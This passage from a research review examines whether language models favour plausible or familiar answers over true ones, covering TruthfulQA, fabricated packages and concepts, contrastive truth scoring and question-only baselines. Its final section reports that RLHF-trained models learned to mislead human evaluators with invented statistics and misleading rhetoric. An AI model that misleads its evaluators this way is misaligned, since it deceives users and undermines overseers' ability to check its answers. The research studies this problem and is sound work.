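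Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The most truthful model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, so larger models did worse partly because they gave more informative answers and had more chances to be wrong. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they didn't write answers, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

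The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues selected 437 of them by testing candidates on that model and dropping those it consistently got right. This selection is less likely to explain the decline in other model families. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same syntax but no misconception behind them. For the models of 2021, TruthfulQA is good evidence for Claim A, that larger models' answers sound better but are no truer.

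TruthfulQA was one of the first known cases of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* describes another case that depends directly on plausibility. James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested models on sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts" and "few squirrels gather nails". "Few" should make "nails" the better ending, but larger models handled these sentences worse. Michaelov thinks the larger models had learned a stronger association between squirrels and nuts, rather than become worse at understanding "few". Other researchers found that performance on some inverse-scaling tasks, but not all, recovered in still larger models.

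Performance on TruthfulQA now improves with model size. In Shen's tests of post-trained models, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 22.4% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 78.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Guessing would score about 26%, so misconceptions may still have lowered the smallest model's score, although the difference is only about two standard errors. The models of 2021 may have been in the "distracted phase" described earlier, in which a model favors one particular wrong answer.

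This reversal counts against Claim A, because a model that relied only on familiarity should keep choosing the misconceptions. However, TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its answers during training. Post-training may also have taught them to reject popular myths.

In the original multiple-choice version, the right option always came first. Shen fixed this flaw before testing, but it could inflate other published scores. A model that always chose A would score 100% on the 817 questions in their original form, but only 24.8% after Shen shuffled the options. A model that knew half the answers and chose A 60% of the time on the rest would score 80% on the original version, but only about 63% with four shuffled options. The flaw doesn't affect Lin and colleagues' results, because they calculated the likelihood of each answer separately instead of asking the model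 to choose a letter.

### Packages and concepts that don't exist

Questions about things that sound real but don't exist also test whether a model can tell plausibility from truth. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy. Some asked for the theoretically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others involved software packages or features that sounded real but didn't exist, such as the JavaScript package dotenv-vault-lite. The table shows how often models complied by producing code or claims that had no basis.

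| Model size | Number of models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible inventions | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters or fewer | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but the five largest still fabricated on 85% of the requests for invented JavaScript and Rust packages. The fall to 85% depends on MiniMax-M3, which fabricated on half of them. The other four averaged about 94%, slightly worse than the middle group.

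The size groups also differ in age and training. The fairest comparison is between OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, which share a training recipe. The larger model did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but not on plausible inventions (80% against 79%).

One likely reason for the contrast is that textbooks explain why some algorithms are impossible, but hardly anyone writes that a particular package doesn't exist. A model has to recognize that it has never encountered the name, which is harder when the name looks familiar. Models accepted a misspelled version of a real package name on only 14% of prompts, but accepted an invented JavaScript package with a correctly spelled name on 94%. They seem to have responded to whether the name looked odd, which fits Claim A.

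Still, the models may have had some information about what exists. In 19% of the fabrications, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway. The wording of the request also mattered, with models fabricating on 64% of requests for internal documentation but only 43% of those from someone learning the language. The models leaned heavily towards complying, and refused just one of 1,547 matched requests that were possible. Refusing more readily might have prevented many fabrications without any new knowledge.

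In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested language models on non-existent concepts outside programming. They generated 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" from "nuclear chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Human raters found the invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones.

Jung and Gonen asked models two kinds of question about a concept. One asked whether it existed, and the other assumed that it did and asked about its meaning, date or place. The table shows how often a model responded as if an invented concept were real, averaged over terms and names.

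| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked its meaning, date or place |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 26% |

Qwen3 improved up to 14 billion parameters, but most of the gain disappeared at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was slightly better than the 8-billion version at the direct question but much worse at the others. Newer models didn't improve steadily either. On questions about meaning, date or place, the average rate was 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 26% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

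The two largest open models usually recognised an invented concept when asked directly, so many of their other errors came from accepting the question's assumption. Some smaller models look good partly because they decline so often. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was also among the most likely to decline questions about common, real concepts. The increase in errors from Llama 8B to 70B could therefore come from declining less often rather than from worse discrimination.

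Jung and Gonen's comparison with real concepts suggests that models respond to familiarity rather than existence. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined questions about invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare real concepts, but only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. A model that declines when a name is unfamiliar will avoid many false answers, but it will also decline questions about obscure real concepts and answer questions about invented ones that sound familiar.

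### Cancelling plausibility by subtraction

The likelihood of a statement depends on its wording and topic as well as its truth. *Truth in Contrast* tries to separate these by calculating the likelihood of the same statement after two introductions, one calling it factually true and the other factually false. The score is the difference

log q(statement | "true") − log q(statement | "false"),

where q is the probability the model gives to the statement, averaged over its length. If familiar wording raises both log-likelihoods by the same amount, the subtraction removes its effect. These invented numbers illustrate the idea:

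| Statement | After "true" | After "false" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | −2.0 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | −2.3 | −2.6 | +0.3 |

Sydney has the higher likelihood after the "true" introduction, but Canberra has the higher difference.

The researchers tested models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The average AUROC was 0.63 using only the "true" introduction, 0.60 using only the "false" one and 0.69 using the difference. In English, the difference had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the likelihood of the statement on its own.

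The improvement is evidence against the strongest form of Claim A, because the models' probabilities contain information about truth that the plausibility of the wording obscures. But the improvement is modest, and plain likelihood already separated true statements from false ones fairly well, either because the true ones were more plausible or because the models knew some of the facts. Asking the models directly whether a statement was true and comparing the probabilities of the two replies worked equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.69.

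Subtraction should also improve calibration when the two log-likelihoods contain similar errors. If the errors have the same mean, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, and the proportion of true statements is known, the root-mean-square calibration error is at most

σ√(1 − ρ) / (2√2).

With σ = 1, the limit falls from 0.35 when the errors are unrelated to 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9.

The difference can't remove every kind of plausibility. People who repeat a misconception usually present it as true, so "smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck" may be more likely after the "true" introduction. The method corrects for familiar wording better than for popular belief, and its test statements weren't designed around misconceptions.

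AUROC generally rose with model size in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, as expected if larger models know more. In Gemma 4, however, the 4-billion-parameter model had a higher AUROC than the 12-billion-parameter model.

### How much can the question alone predict?

Familiarity can also make a model look good at recognising its own errors if its confidence reflects only how famous the subject is. One check is a question-only baseline, a simple classifier that is given the words of the question but not the model's answer or internal activations. If this classifier predicts correctness as well as the model's confidence does, the confidence may contain no additional information.

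The Qwen2.5 study described earlier, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, includes such a baseline, built from weighted word counts. In nine of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, a probe of the model's activations did no better than the word counts at the first layer where the probe became informative. Across all 11, the word counts averaged an AUROC of 0.81, and the probe averaged 0.88 at its best layer. The activations therefore seem to contain some extra information, though choosing the best of 21 layers after seeing the results inflates the probe's score.

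Both were predicting whether a model's sampled answers would agree, not whether they would be right, so the figures don't measure error discrimination directly, but they show how high an AUROC can be without access to the model. Anyone testing Claim B (more facts, but no better recognition of errors) could train a word-count classifier on each model's right and wrong answers and see whether the model's advantage over the classifier grows with size.

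A question-only baseline can't explain answer discrimination, because the true and false candidates belong to the same question. The equivalent check for discrimination is a classifier that sees only the candidate answers. It would show whether true answers tend to be longer, more cautious or more familiar than false ones.

### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

So far, plausibility has meant how likely a statement looks to a model, but it can also mean how convincing an answer is to a reader. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

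In the question-answering experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming experiment, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program written by another model worked. Each experiment used 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

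Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward from a model that imitated human judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward from a model of general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because the students mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
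|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their outputs more often. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the questions, which is worse than chance. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less often.

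This is what Claim A would look like if training rather than size caused the change. It also fits the 2024 *Nature* study, in which human checkers often accepted wrong answers as right. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training setup left the model little chance of learning to answer correctly. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it.

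Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general-preference reward, the full passages and a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but truncated the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounted for most of the gain. They tested only this one setting and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they don't know whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

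In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that shortening text is common in popular training software. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with limited time can't check long documents either. The original result is therefore best read as evidence about training when neither the model nor its judge can check the answer. When both could check it, training made the model more accurate.

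Liang and colleagues (2025) found a related effect: after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, but misleading language also became more common. On political questions, vague qualifiers rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, while unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements each rose by about 4%. The study measured how models wrote and did not test whether readers came to believe anything false. Like Wen and colleagues' experiments, it compared models before and after RLHF, so it supports the view that post-training can make text more persuasive. It doesn't test whether larger models are more persuasive than smaller ones.
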